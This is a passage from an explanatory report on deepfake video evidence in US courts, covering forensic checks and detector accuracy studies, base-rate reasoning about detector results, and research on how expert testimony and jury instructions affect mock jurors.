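Interviews with real jurors could fill some of the gaps. Jurors in the United States are often free to discuss a case once it is over, so researchers could ask those who heard a deepfake claim whether anyone in the jury room took it seriously. They could start with the jurors who convicted Guy Reffitt, whose lawyer suggested that recordings of him might be deepfakes. Those jurors could say whether the suggestion came up, but not how they would have voted without it.

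## How reliably experts and software can tell real video from fake

No test can reliably tell real video from fake across all kinds of footage. If one existed, it would settle most deepfake claims before they reached a jury. An examiner can still establish a good deal about a particular file, especially if she has the device that recorded it.

### Examining the shop video

In the robbery case, the examiner should start with the recorder. If it still holds the original footage, she can compare that with the manager's copy. Many recorders overwrite old footage after a few weeks, so the police need to collect the footage early.

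She can also check the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, according to the journalism institute Poynter. If a police officer recorded the hash the morning after the robbery, a match shows that the file in court is the one the manager copied, but not that the video accurately depicts what happened in the shop. A mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because trimming the clip or saving it in another format also changes the hash.

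Metadata is the information stored with a video, such as the date, the device and the software that last saved the file. It can expose a careless forger, for example if it lists an editing program that the video's supposed source doesn't use. But free software can rewrite metadata, and many websites and messaging apps remove it.

Compression also leaves traces that can reveal editing. To save space, a video file stores a complete picture every so often and, for the frames in between, only what has changed. If someone cuts out frames and saves the file again, the second compression may disturb this pattern. A patch pasted in from another video may also have a different compression history from its surroundings. These traces can show that someone saved the file twice, and sometimes where the edit is. But exporting a clip from a recorder or sending it through a messaging app also compresses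 it again, which can disturb the pattern in a similar way and erase the other traces of editing.

The pixels in a camera's sensor do not all respond to light in exactly the same way, and the differences leave a faint fixed pattern in everything the camera records. To check a disputed clip, an examiner can film a blank wall with the camera thought to have recorded it, average the frames until only the pattern remains, and measure how well that pattern matches the clip. A strong match is good evidence that this camera recorded the clip, and an area without the pattern may have been inserted. Heavy compression can hide the pattern, and cropping or resizing shifts it, so the examiner has to search for the right alignment. A match also can't rule out that someone used the camera to film a fake playing on a screen.

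Other checks use the scene's geometry. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who testifies in court, looks at vanishing points and shadows, according to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025). The parallel edges of a real shop counter should meet at a single point when extended across the picture. Lines drawn from points on shadows through the matching points on the objects should lead back to the lamp. Compression hardly affects these checks because they depend on the positions of large objects, and a clear violation is strong evidence of a fake. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a video is real, because someone who put the defendant's face on the real robber's body would leave the counter and most of the shadows unchanged. Sophisticated fakes are also increasingly testing Farid's physical checks, according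 to Science (2026).

Farid's team also checks whether the noise in a picture resembles a camera's or a generator's. *A Conservation-of-Trace Framework for Authenticating Imagery in the Age of Generative AI*, from the forensic software vendor Paraben, attributes part of the difference to how generators build a picture. They repeatedly enlarge a small representation of it, which leaves regular patterns that are nearly invisible but show up in a frequency analysis. Resizing and recompression can weaken these patterns, and a new generator may leave different ones.

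If the person's face is clear enough, an examiner can look for a pulse. A New York Times profile of Farid, partly reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026), reports that he can sometimes detect a heartbeat from tiny changes in skin colour, which AI avatars lacked. He has also helped to invent tools that check mannerisms and vocal inflections. None of these methods would work on footage in which a robber's face is a blur of a few dozen pixels.

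AI enhancement interferes with most of these methods. If a detective has used AI to sharpen the shop video, the software may have replaced the camera's noise and compression traces with its own. The examiner would then correctly find signs of AI in a recording of a real robbery, and she would need the unsharpened file to assess the robber's face.

### Records that travel with the file

Provenance records document a file's origin when it is made, so nobody has to work it out later. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called Content Credentials. A camera that supports C2PA computes a hash of each recording, adds a statement of where the recording came from, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Editing programs that support the standard add their own signed entries, and AI generators can sign their output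 as AI-made. After any other change, the file no longer matches its record.

A valid camera record shows that a device with the right key signed the file and that any later changes are listed in the record. It can't show that the scene was real, because the camera could have filmed a screen. The more common problem is a missing record, since many existing security cameras don't sign footage and X, formerly Twitter, strips the metadata from uploaded files. A missing record is therefore no reason to doubt the shop video.

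Some AI companies also hide a watermark in the picture itself. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (July 2026), Junade Ali of the Alan Turing Institute looked for one such watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, in 200 images from OpenAI's generator GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X in late April. OpenAI's checking tool found the watermark in 36 of them, all posted on or after 25 April, and in none of 200 real photographs.

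Finding a watermark is thus good evidence that AI made or altered an image, but failing to find one is poor evidence that the image is real. Even among the 55 AI images posted from 25 April onwards, 19 had no detectable watermark, perhaps because people had made some of them earlier. A forger can also choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

### Detectors that give a score

A trained detector is software that has learned statistical differences between real and fake videos from thousands of examples. Given a clip, it returns a score, for example 0.83 on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (fake). Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a video as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false positives (real videos flagged as fake).

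Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. AUROC does not depend on the threshold score for labeling a video fake. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent, and random guessing gives 50 percent.

Detectors performed close to chance on new generators in two tests from the second half of 2026. In one, from September, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested nine published detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking to an audience, camera or interviewer and 2,420 fakes from seven generators, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine. The detectors' AUROCs were between 44 and 70 percent, down from between 76 and 94 percent on a 2025 collection of manipulated faces. Two detectors were also compared on commercial and open-source generators,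 and both did much worse on the commercial ones, at 34.5 and 48.3 percent. An AUROC below 50 percent means a detector tends to give real videos higher fake scores than the fakes.

This was a harsh test because all nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, while the new clips were entirely synthetic. A detector trained on newer fakes should do better, but only until somebody uses a generator it wasn't trained on. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes a detector that did well on the generators in its training data and was 86 percent accurate on one that wasn't, but did poorly on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. It was 97 percent accurate on one category of Stable Video clips and 37 percent accurate on clips that a related model had made from still images.

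The second test used material more like the evidence in a war-crimes trial. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to create fake videos from the first frame of each. Seven detectors had average AUROCs between 44 and 57 percent on the resulting 16,056 fakes. When the researchers set the thresholds so that the detectors wrongly flagged 5 percent of real videos, the detectors caught only about 3 to 7.5 percent of the fakes, roughly what flagging videos at random would catch.

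Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. They tested two AI models, in five configurations, that other researchers had trained to detect generated video. These caught an average of 46.0 percent of fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4 percent afterwards. A phone video that has passed through several apps on its way to court may have suffered similar damage, unlike a clip copied straight from a shop's recorder.

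### People compared with software

People can spot at least some kinds of fake better than detection software can. In early 2025, an American judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. They put other people's faces on his body, and detection software failed to spot the fakes. The researchers suspected it failed because the camera moved a lot and the face was small and often partly hidden.

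*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, March 2026) compared people with 95 software detectors. Volunteers filmed themselves at home doing ordinary things such as drinking coffee, and the researchers used face-swapping tools to make 500 fakes to set beside 500 real recordings. The average detector correctly classified 53.7 percent of these videos, and the average person 78.4 percent. On a benchmark of better-lit YouTube videos, detectors were right 61.0 percent of the time and people 74.3 percent.

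People and detectors also made different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues combined the judgments within each group and looked at the phone videos that only one group got badly wrong. People misjudged eight, all fakes that they took for real, while the software misjudged seven, all real videos that it rated as fake. Fifteen videos are too few to give precise rates. But the software's errors are more useful to a guilty defendant, because they give his lawyer a test result against a genuine recording.

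Some detectors tended to flag real phone videos as fake, perhaps because of compression artifacts, whereas those in the simulated-sharing test missed nearly every fake. An examiner therefore can't simply correct for a bias in one direction.

People's good result probably doesn't extend to the newest generators either. All the fakes were face swaps, and Shykula and colleagues found that detection depends heavily on the kind of fake. Their participants caught 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two older collections but only 52.6 percent of the new ones. They did about equally well on real videos in each case.

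*Synthetic Realities* (November 2026) reports on 87 people who each judged 36 clips, half of them real. The fakes were generated from written prompts, animated from still pictures, or "outpainted", meaning that AI had added new surroundings to existing footage. The table shows how people did in the three most recent tests.

| Test | Fakes people caught | Real videos people recognized |
|---|---|---|
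| Shykula and colleagues, public speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, crises | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| *Synthetic Realities*, mixed scenes | 43% from prompts, 49% outpainted, 79% from stills | 64% |

In these tests, people called between 24 and 36 percent of the real videos fake. They knew that many of the clips were fake, so jurors who see one security video with no warning would probably be less suspicious. The averages also combine generators with very different detection rates. In the crisis videos, people caught only 40.7 percent of the fakes made with Seedance 2.0 and 45.1 percent of those made with Kling.

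Having 12 jurors might help. Postiglione and colleagues had about six ratings for each phone video, and combining them raised the accuracy of human judgment from 78.4 to 92.8 percent. But pooling only cancels mistakes that people make separately, so it doesn't help when all the jurors miss the same clue. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) gathered ten judgments on each of 96 videos from older collections and found that pooling did not help identify the fakes that most people missed. Liang and colleagues found 633 fakes that all five of their reviewers took for real.

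Still photographs are no easier to judge. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, June 2026) tested pictures of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as a damaged car, spoiled food or a receipt. It paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 AI versions from six generators. The 136 lay participants were right 64.8 percent of the time overall, and about half the time on images from the two strongest generators. Four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never called a real photograph fake, but they caught an average of 5.9 percent of the fakes from the best generator.

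### What a positive result is worth

Even a good detector can mislead a court if fakes are rare. Suppose a tool catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real videos, which is far better than the detectors did on the newest generators. A fake is then nine times as likely as a real video to be flagged, a likelihood ratio of 9. The table shows the results if courts ran the tool on 1,000 disputed videos.

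| | If 2% are fake | If 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
| Real videos flagged | 98 of 980 | 50 of 500 |
| Chance that a flagged video is fake | 18 of 116 (16%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Chance that an unflagged video is fake | 2 of 884 (0.2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The tool works equally well in both columns, but the first has so many real videos that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are fakes. An expert could correctly tell jurors that the tool is "90 percent accurate," but anyone who concluded that a flagged video is 90 percent likely to be fake could be badly wrong.

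Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth for disputed videos in court. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. That estimate doesn't apply to footage a manager copied from his own recorder, which belongs much nearer the first column. A clip that reached the police anonymously a week before the trial might belong nearer the second. The starting figure has to come from other evidence about the video, as in the earlier calculation about verdicts.

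A detector score of 0.97 does not mean there is a 97 percent chance that the video is fake. In the phone-video test, the detectors' average confidence was almost as high when they were wrong (0.798) as when they were right (0.815). People were noticeably less confident when they were wrong, but how good they expected to be did not predict how well they did.

A party can also run many tools and report only the result it likes. If ten independent tools each wrongly flag 10 percent of real videos as fake, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will flag a given real video. The defence lawyer in the robbery case could truthfully say that detection software had identified the shop video as a deepfake, without mentioning the other nine tools.

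Farid said in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that keeping false positives low is the hardest part of building a detector. If a tool keeps labeling real people as fake, he said, its users will ignore it the way they ignore car alarms.

### When the tests find nothing

In the table, a clean result makes a video considerably more likely to be real, but only because the imaginary tool catches 90 percent of fakes. The seven detectors in the crisis-video test caught far fewer. The best of them at the 5 percent threshold caught 7.5 percent, so it would pass 95 percent of real videos and 92.5 percent of fakes. A juror who initially thought a video had a 50 percent chance of being fake should lower that estimate only to 49.3 percent after a clean result.

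An expert could therefore testify truthfully that software found no sign of manipulation and still tell jurors almost nothing about whether a video is real. The same is true of a clean result from the AI models that never wrongly flagged a photograph, because they missed most of the best fakes. A flag from one of those models would be much stronger evidence.

An expert who has examined a video's noise, compression, shadows and metadata and found nothing wrong has stronger grounds for calling it real, because a forger would have had to get all of them right. But the value of that finding depends on how often the same examination would expose a fake that looked as convincing. If the video has been sent through several messaging apps, most of the traces an expert looks for may be gone, whether it is real or not.

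Positive evidence that the video is real is worth more. If the shop video matches the footage still on the recorder and has the sensor pattern of the camera above the counter, a forger would have needed access to the shop's equipment. The prosecutor can then argue about who could have had that access, an ordinary question of fact that doesn't depend on how good the latest generators are. The defence can still ask the expert whether she can rule out a deepfake altogether, and an honest expert will say no.

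### Requiring several methods to agree

In July 2026, Ali proposed treating an item as fake only when independent detection methods agree. He tested this on 400 images, half real photographs and half generated by GPT-Image-2, using four detectors and the SynthID check.

| Methods that must flag an image | Real photographs flagged | AI images caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 28% | 98% |
| At least two | 2% | 91.5% |
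| At least three | 0% | 69% |

Requiring a second method to agree removed most of the false positives with little downside. If 2 percent of disputed images were fake, a flag from any one method would be right about 7 percent of the time, and a flag from two would be right about 48 percent of the time. The 0 percent false positive rate in the last row comes from only 200 real photographs, and Ali calculates that the true rate could be as high as about 1.8 percent.

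The rule's success also depended heavily on one detector, a commercial product from Hive Moderation that had apparently already learned to recognize GPT-Image-2. By itself, it caught 84 percent of the AI images without flagging any real photographs, which was better than agreement among three methods. Ali also ran the other three detectors, which were older than GPT-Image-2, on 4,000 images. Requiring two of them to agree reduced false positives from 20.7 to 1.7 percent but caught only 69.5 percent of the fakes. Requiring all three to agree caught 6.5 percent. Requiring agreement therefore misses many more fakes when the generator is unfamiliar.

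Agreement between detection methods is useful only if they make their mistakes independently. Two of the three older detectors wrongly flagged 336 and 110 of the 2,000 real photographs. If their errors were independent, both would have flagged about 18 of the same photographs, but 33 were flagged by at least two of the three detectors. The errors therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, though far from completely. Tan and colleagues found a stronger overlap among four AI models, which tended to make the same errors, so agreement among them adds little to one model's answer. The models' errors had little connection with those of the people in the study.

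The proposal also has not been tested on video. Ali's real photographs came from Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, so the detectors may have had an easier job than they would with pictures from current phones, which often process images heavily. Still, the reasoning applies to the shop video. Two detectors trained on the same collection of fakes may make the same mistakes. A sensor match, a check of the recorder and an analysis of the shadows each test something different, so a forger would have to defeat them separately.

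Tan and colleagues similarly recommend combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and provenance records such as C2PA. Adding software to human judgment does not always help, though. On the YouTube videos, Postiglione and colleagues raised accuracy from 89.0 to 94.1 percent by combining the pooled human ratings with the detectors' ratings. On the phone videos, where the detectors performed close to chance, the combination was no more accurate than the people alone.

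### What Farid says about his own limits

Farid has spent decades in digital forensics, but he says he can no longer rely on his eyes. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarizes the Times profile, reports that he has begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. He also told an interviewer that deepfakes now evade tools he created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

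Yet he told his students he was still confident that he could solve almost any AI mystery, given time. His main difficulty with social media is lack of time, because he says a fake can do its damage there within 20 minutes. Courts can usually wait months, so the obstacle there is more likely to be the cost of an expert, as in Pfefferkorn's police-brutality example.

He told Scientific American that his team looks for artifacts that appear across many generators and that it expects to survive recompression and resizing. In court he points to the specific artifact instead of asking jurors to accept a detector's finding that a video is fake "because the computer told me so". The other side's expert can then look for the same artifact and dispute it. Nearly all disputed court videos are files, which he said are harder to check than live video calls because a forger can spend all day perfecting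 a file.

Farid's confidence deserves some weight because he has done this work for so long, but he also co-founded GetReal, a company that sells deepfake detection. More importantly, his confidence can't substitute for a measured error rate. The studies described here tested software and lay viewers, but none tested an experienced examiner who could use every method and had weeks to work on each file. Researchers could do this by giving examiners a few hundred recordings, including some real videos that someone had recompressed or sharpened with AI, along with the devices that supposedly made the recordings. Without such a test, an expert who says the shop video is genuine can explain her reasons but can't tell the jury how often examiners like her are wrong.

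## Whether expert testimony and instructions correct jurors

Step 6 of the argument is that expert testimony and jury instructions do not undo the doubt a false deepfake claim creates. Researchers have tested both on mock jurors for decades, but nearly always using evidence from fingerprints, eyewitnesses or psychological research, and rarely using disputed video.

### What an expert may say

Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert in federal court must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts and applies reliable methods properly. The standard for admitting the video itself is lower, because the judge need only decide that a reasonable juror could find it genuine. A judge could therefore admit the shop video but exclude a defence expert whose only support is a detector's score. The Supreme Court has told judges to consider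 a method's error rate, as the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Detectors do little better than chance on output from the newest generators.

Rulemakers amended Rule 702 in 2023, partly because forensic experts were overstating their conclusions. Capra (2024), the Advisory Committee's reporter, recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that courts routinely let experts claim more certainty than their methods supported. Judges must now exclude an opinion that goes beyond what the method can show. Under the official note, quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*, forensic experts should "avoid assertions of absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective and so open to error.

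The examiner in the robbery case could give a categorical opinion, which is a flat statement such as "the camera above the counter recorded this video". She could add an error rate, for example that examiners in a test wrongly matched clips to cameras 2 times in 100. Or she could give a likelihood ratio, such as 500 in favour of this camera over any other. Both numbers are invented.

Experts do not always understand error rates. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, a judge recalls asking a firearms expert for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because the defendant had been convicted in every case in which he had testified. The judge let him show the jury enlarged pictures of the marks on the bullet and the gun and say that the bullet more likely than not came from that gun, but nothing stronger. A judge could limit a video examiner in the same way.

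### How jurors react when an expert admits she could be wrong

Jurors seem to care less about how strongly an expert words a conclusion than about whether the expert admits to a possible mistake. In 2013 the law professors Garrett and Mitchell told 1,252 people, mostly from the United States and India, about a masked man who robbed a convenience store and a man the police arrested nearby. Most participants also read one of 15 versions of a fingerprint examiner's conclusion. Participants rated how likely the arrested man was to be the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 meaning even odds.

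| What the examiner said | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no fingerprint evidence) | 3.16 |
| The prints match, in plain wording | 4.38 |
| The prints match, with claims of certainty or precision | 4.45 |
| The prints match, but another person's might too | 3.50 |
| The comparison was inconclusive | 3.03 |
| The prints are not the defendant's | 3.06 |

Claiming certainty had no more effect than simply saying that the prints matched. Conceding that someone else's prints might also match removed most of the effect, and the remaining difference (3.50 versus 3.16) could be chance. But with only 75 to 80 people in each group, the fingerprint may still have had a small effect.

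Garrett and Mitchell then tested the point on 689 Americans. In some versions the examiner said he had never made a mistake, and in others he acknowledged that examiners sometimes do and that the print might not be the defendant's. They also varied how strongly he described the match, whether he explained his method, and whether he made the statement about mistakes in answer to the prosecutor or under cross-examination. Only the content of that statement had an overall effect on guilt ratings.

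These results are discouraging for the prosecutor, because jurors may discount much of her examiner's testimony once the examiner concedes that a deepfake is possible. Unlike the fingerprint examiner, the video examiner can explain how hard the forgery would have been, but nobody has tested whether that explanation offsets the concession.

Jurors are not very good at distinguishing degrees of uncertainty. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich found that people gave about the same weight to a flat statement of a match and a strong statistical match. A weaker statistical match lowered their estimates, but otherwise they hardly distinguished between different match probabilities. But the psychologist Kristy Martire found that small changes in how experts worded their conclusions greatly changed mock jurors' reactions, according to the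 National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. The two results may be compatible, because most of Garrett and Mitchell's wordings claimed a definite match in different ways, while Martire studied how to put likelihood ratios into words.

An experiment on voice comparison may be the better guide to video, because jurors are unfamiliar with both voice comparison and video authentication. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) had 897 people read a mock trial for a convenience store robbery in which the only evidence against the defendant was a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The expert gave either a categorical opinion or a likelihood ratio, and in some versions the judge's instructions included an error rate. A summary by CSAFE, a publicly funded forensic research centre at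 Iowa State University, reports that people convicted less often on the voice evidence. The error rate lowered convictions only when a fingerprint expert had given a categorical opinion.

Perhaps people already doubted voice comparison, so they learned nothing new from the error rate. If jurors also doubt video forensics, they will give the examiner's opinion less weight than a fingerprint match from the start, but they will be less troubled when she admits she could be wrong. The same caution should apply to a defence expert who reports that software flagged the video.

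Jurors can also misunderstand a correct error rate if they overlook how rare fakes are. Kovera, who testifies about eyewitnesses, faced a similar problem with police line-ups, where the proportion of suspects who are guilty affects how many identifications are mistaken. She persuaded a judge to let her explain this with slides, because most people have trouble seeing why that proportion matters.

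### Whether a rival expert helps jurors

If the defence calls its own expert, jurors may end up distrusting both experts instead of working out which one is right. Levett and Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert disputing it. That testimony made jurors doubt both experts without making them better at noticing the flaws. It also made them convict more often, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound.

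When jurors lose faith in both experts, it hurts the side that needed its expert more. In Levett and Kovera's trial this was the defence. In the robbery trial it would be the prosecutor, if she had called the examiner to counter the doubt created by the deepfake claim, because jurors would remain roughly as doubtful as the defence lawyer's claim had made them.

Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, the useful reaction of trusting good evidence more than bad, from scepticism, a general loss of trust. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* summarizes 12 studies from before 1995 of expert testimony about eyewitness mistakes. In 10 of them, the testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the studies could also test whether it made jurors more sensitive to the conditions that affect how well witnesses see, and only two found that it did.

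Kovera reports that a rival expert did help jurors when the expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws in the other side's study and why they undermined its conclusions. That supports Hany Farid's practice of showing jurors a specific artifact. Cross-examination also had mixed results, helping jurors see that a study lacked a control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable or that a study had failed to measure what it was supposed to.

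Deliberation may explain some of the mixed results. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors discussed the case. Cross-examination that exposed the weaknesses in poor research made them more sensitive to its quality, partly because their discussion was more productive. Some of the studies that found cross-examination useless left out deliberation. So a defence lawyer's sharp questions about a weak examiner, or a prosecutor's questions about a detector, may help real juries more than online experiments suggest.

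CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) summarizes a 2021 study by Mitchell and Garrett that measured how much an opposing expert can weaken the other side's expert testimony. They randomly assigned 1,716 people to versions of a robbery trial.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert says that fingerprint comparison in general is subjective | 58% |
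| Defence expert says that his own comparison was inconclusive | 38% |
| Defence expert says that the print cannot be the defendant's | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. A defence expert who excluded the defendant reduced that increase by 44 points, while a general attack on the method reduced it by only 18. This fits the warning experiments, in which specific warnings seemed to have more effect than generic ones. If the pattern carries over, a defence expert who points to something wrong in the shop video will weaken the prosecution's case more than one who explains that no test is perfect. That is a worry if the defence has tried many detectors and reports only the one that flagged the video.

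Mitchell and Garrett's study did not vary which expert was right, so its figures measure how persuasive the experts were, not how well people judged the evidence. Jurors' values also mattered. After the defence expert called the print inconclusive, people who thought it worse to acquit the guilty than to convict the innocent still put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 69 percent on average, compared with about 55 percent among everyone else.

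In CSAFE's report of the study, Mitchell says that a persuasive rebuttal can be much more effective than restricting how an expert words a conclusion. If so, a competent opposing witness would do more than the 2023 amendment to keep jurors from trusting a video examiner too much. But rebuttal helps a false claim that a video is AI-generated as much as a true one, since the defence can also rebut an examiner who is correct.

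### Nobody has tested a deepfake expert

No published experiment appears to have presented mock jurors with a deepfake expert's testimony or a detector's score. The Swansea mock jurors trusted the analyst who had checked the airstrike video, but the researchers reported no comparison group that heard the case without him.

*Hypothetical Courtroom* comes closest to testing this. Participants read about the trial of a psychopathic defendant, in which an expert presented either brain scans or a verbal description, and rated their confidence in the expert. Their confidence fell when they then learned that the expert had used AI. Jurors could react the same way to an examiner who relies on detection software once the defence points out that the software is also AI. But the participants apparently rated the same expert before and after learning about the AI, so they may have guessed that the researchers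 expected them to change their minds.

### Expecting proof for every video

One survey gives the original CSI effect some support. Florida International University's *Do defense attorneys have new elements to consider* reports that 36 percent of jurors surveyed expected fingerprint evidence in every criminal case. But jurors who expect fingerprint evidence may still convict on good testimony without it, and the survey figure doesn't establish that television caused the expectation.

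Pfefferkorn's reverse CSI effect, in which jurors discount untested video, is even less certain. No experiment seems to have measured it, and *Video's Day in Court*, a 2025 report from the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, presents it as a possibility. The report warns that the effect would make trials longer and more expensive and would burden parties with less money.

Garrett and Mitchell's table suggests that jurors may be less demanding than this. People who read that the fingerprint comparison was inconclusive rated the defendant about as likely to be guilty as people who read nothing about fingerprints. But the case was so weak that ratings had little room to fall, and the fingerprints were extra evidence, whereas doubts about the shop video would affect the main evidence.

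Researchers could test the reverse effect with the robbery trial by leaving out any deepfake claim and varying only whether an examiner testifies that the video is authentic. If jurors convict much less often without the examiner, prosecutors will need one routinely. Jurors might instead be satisfied by the manager's account of copying the file, which costs nothing. The Swansea jurors wanted to hear from the person who had filmed the airstrike, which suggests that an ordinary witness may provide much of the assurance jurors want.

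### Who pays for the expert

Estimates of what an examination costs vary widely. Kellner's *The End of Reality?* (2025) gives a range from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand dollars per project, and more in high-profile cases. The law professor Rebecca Delfino (2025) writes in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* that an examination can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Both may be right, because a quick check of a file costs far less than a full examination and testimony against a rival expert.

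Delfino describes the case of Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania woman whom prosecutors accused in 2021 of making AI-altered videos to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. Spone denied it but could not afford a forensic examination to rebut the claim. After the case drew press attention, a private firm analysed the files for free, and prosecutors later admitted that they could not prove the videos were fake.

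American law gives little help to a party who can't afford an expert. Each side normally pays its own costs. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that the winner of a federal case can recover only small attendance fees and travel expenses for its expert witnesses, unless Congress provides otherwise. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, but Delfino says that the parties usually split the bill and that courts rarely excuse anyone from paying because of hardship.

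In Mitchell and Garrett's study, mock jurors convicted 76 percent of the time when only the prosecution had an expert and 38 percent of the time when a defence expert called the comparison inconclusive. The results suggest that a defendant framed with a fake video may face the higher conviction rate if they cannot pay for an examiner.

Delfino proposes that whoever offers a deepfake, or claims that the other side's evidence is one, should at first pay for the forensic work and any hearing. A party that shows financial hardship and a good-faith basis for its position could ask the judge to shift the cost to the other side or have the court pay for a neutral expert. In Pfefferkorn's police-brutality example, the officers' lawyers would have to pay to test the bystander's video, so the plaintiff would not have to withdraw it.

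The proposal works less well for the robbery defendant if he is poor and telling the truth, because he must first show a good-faith basis, which may be hard without the expert he can't afford. Delfino, as quoted by Kellner, says the government should pay in criminal cases because it has the burden of proof. She doubts that this will always happen, since it depends on resources.

### Telling jurors to ignore something

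Judges give two kinds of instruction about evidence (Sklansky, 2015). An instruction to disregard requires jurors to ignore something they have already seen or heard, and a limiting instruction allows them to use it for one purpose only. In a deepfake dispute, a judge might tell jurors to disregard a video that has turned out to be fake, or to ignore a lawyer's unsupported suggestion that a video is fake.

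Instructions to disregard evidence are unreliable. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. According to the more recent *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, appeals courts still treat the instruction as enough protection for defendants.

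Whether jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence seems to depend on the judge's reason for it. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, quotes a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and a colleague, which found that jurors comply when the evidence lacks credibility but not when the judge excludes it on a legal technicality. This makes sense if jurors are trying to reach the right answer, because a confession may be true even if it was obtained illegally.

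Many people in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments still relied on a confession that they accepted was a deepfake, even though a fake video should be easy to disregard because the judge would be excluding it as untrue. In a trial with other evidence, a judge who explains how she knows the video is fake may be better able to get jurors to disregard it.

The 1997 finding also suggests that a judge faced with a baseless claim that the shop video is fake should tell jurors that nobody has offered evidence of alteration. That gives them a reason to disbelieve the claim, whereas if she says only that the rules forbid the argument, they may suspect that she is keeping something from them. She must also make clear that the prosecutor still has to prove the video genuine, or jurors may conclude that the defendant has to prove it fake.

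### Delfino's instruction

In *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023), Delfino proposes that the judge alone decide whether a video is authentic. A judge who found it authentic would tell jurors that they must accept it as genuine and may decide only how much weight it deserves. The judge would also order the lawyers not to argue that it is a deepfake. The defence lawyer in the robbery trial could still argue that the man in the video is somebody else, but not that AI put his client there.

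The order to the lawyers would probably do more than the instruction, because jurors who never hear the claim have less doubt to suppress. Nobody has tested the instruction, but on its own it requires jurors to stop doubting something, which may be as hard as disregarding something they believe.

Delfino argues for trusting judges partly because of their experience. She cites a study in which 15 percent of judges, compared with 49 percent of mock jurors, accepted a hypothetical defence lawyer's fallacious argument that DNA evidence was irrelevant. But Kovera and a colleague found that the quality of a psychologist's research did not affect whether judges would admit her testimony. Legal training also gave no advantage in the study of authentic and AI-generated items, whose participants included judges and lawyers. Delfino acknowledges that no published study had examined how well judges spot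 deepfakes. If a judge wrongly accepted a fake shop video, the instruction would require the jury to accept it too, and an innocent defendant could not tell them what had happened.

Whether the instruction would act as a generic warning depends on its wording, and Delfino describes its content without drafting the words. "The court has determined that this video is not a deepfake" might raise the possibility of a fake for a juror who had not thought of it, and Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that even a generic mention of deepfakes can lower guilt ratings. A reassurance about the particular video might cancel that effect, but a judge can avoid the risk by not mentioning deepfakes or AI, as in "You must accept that this is a genuine recording from the shop's camera."

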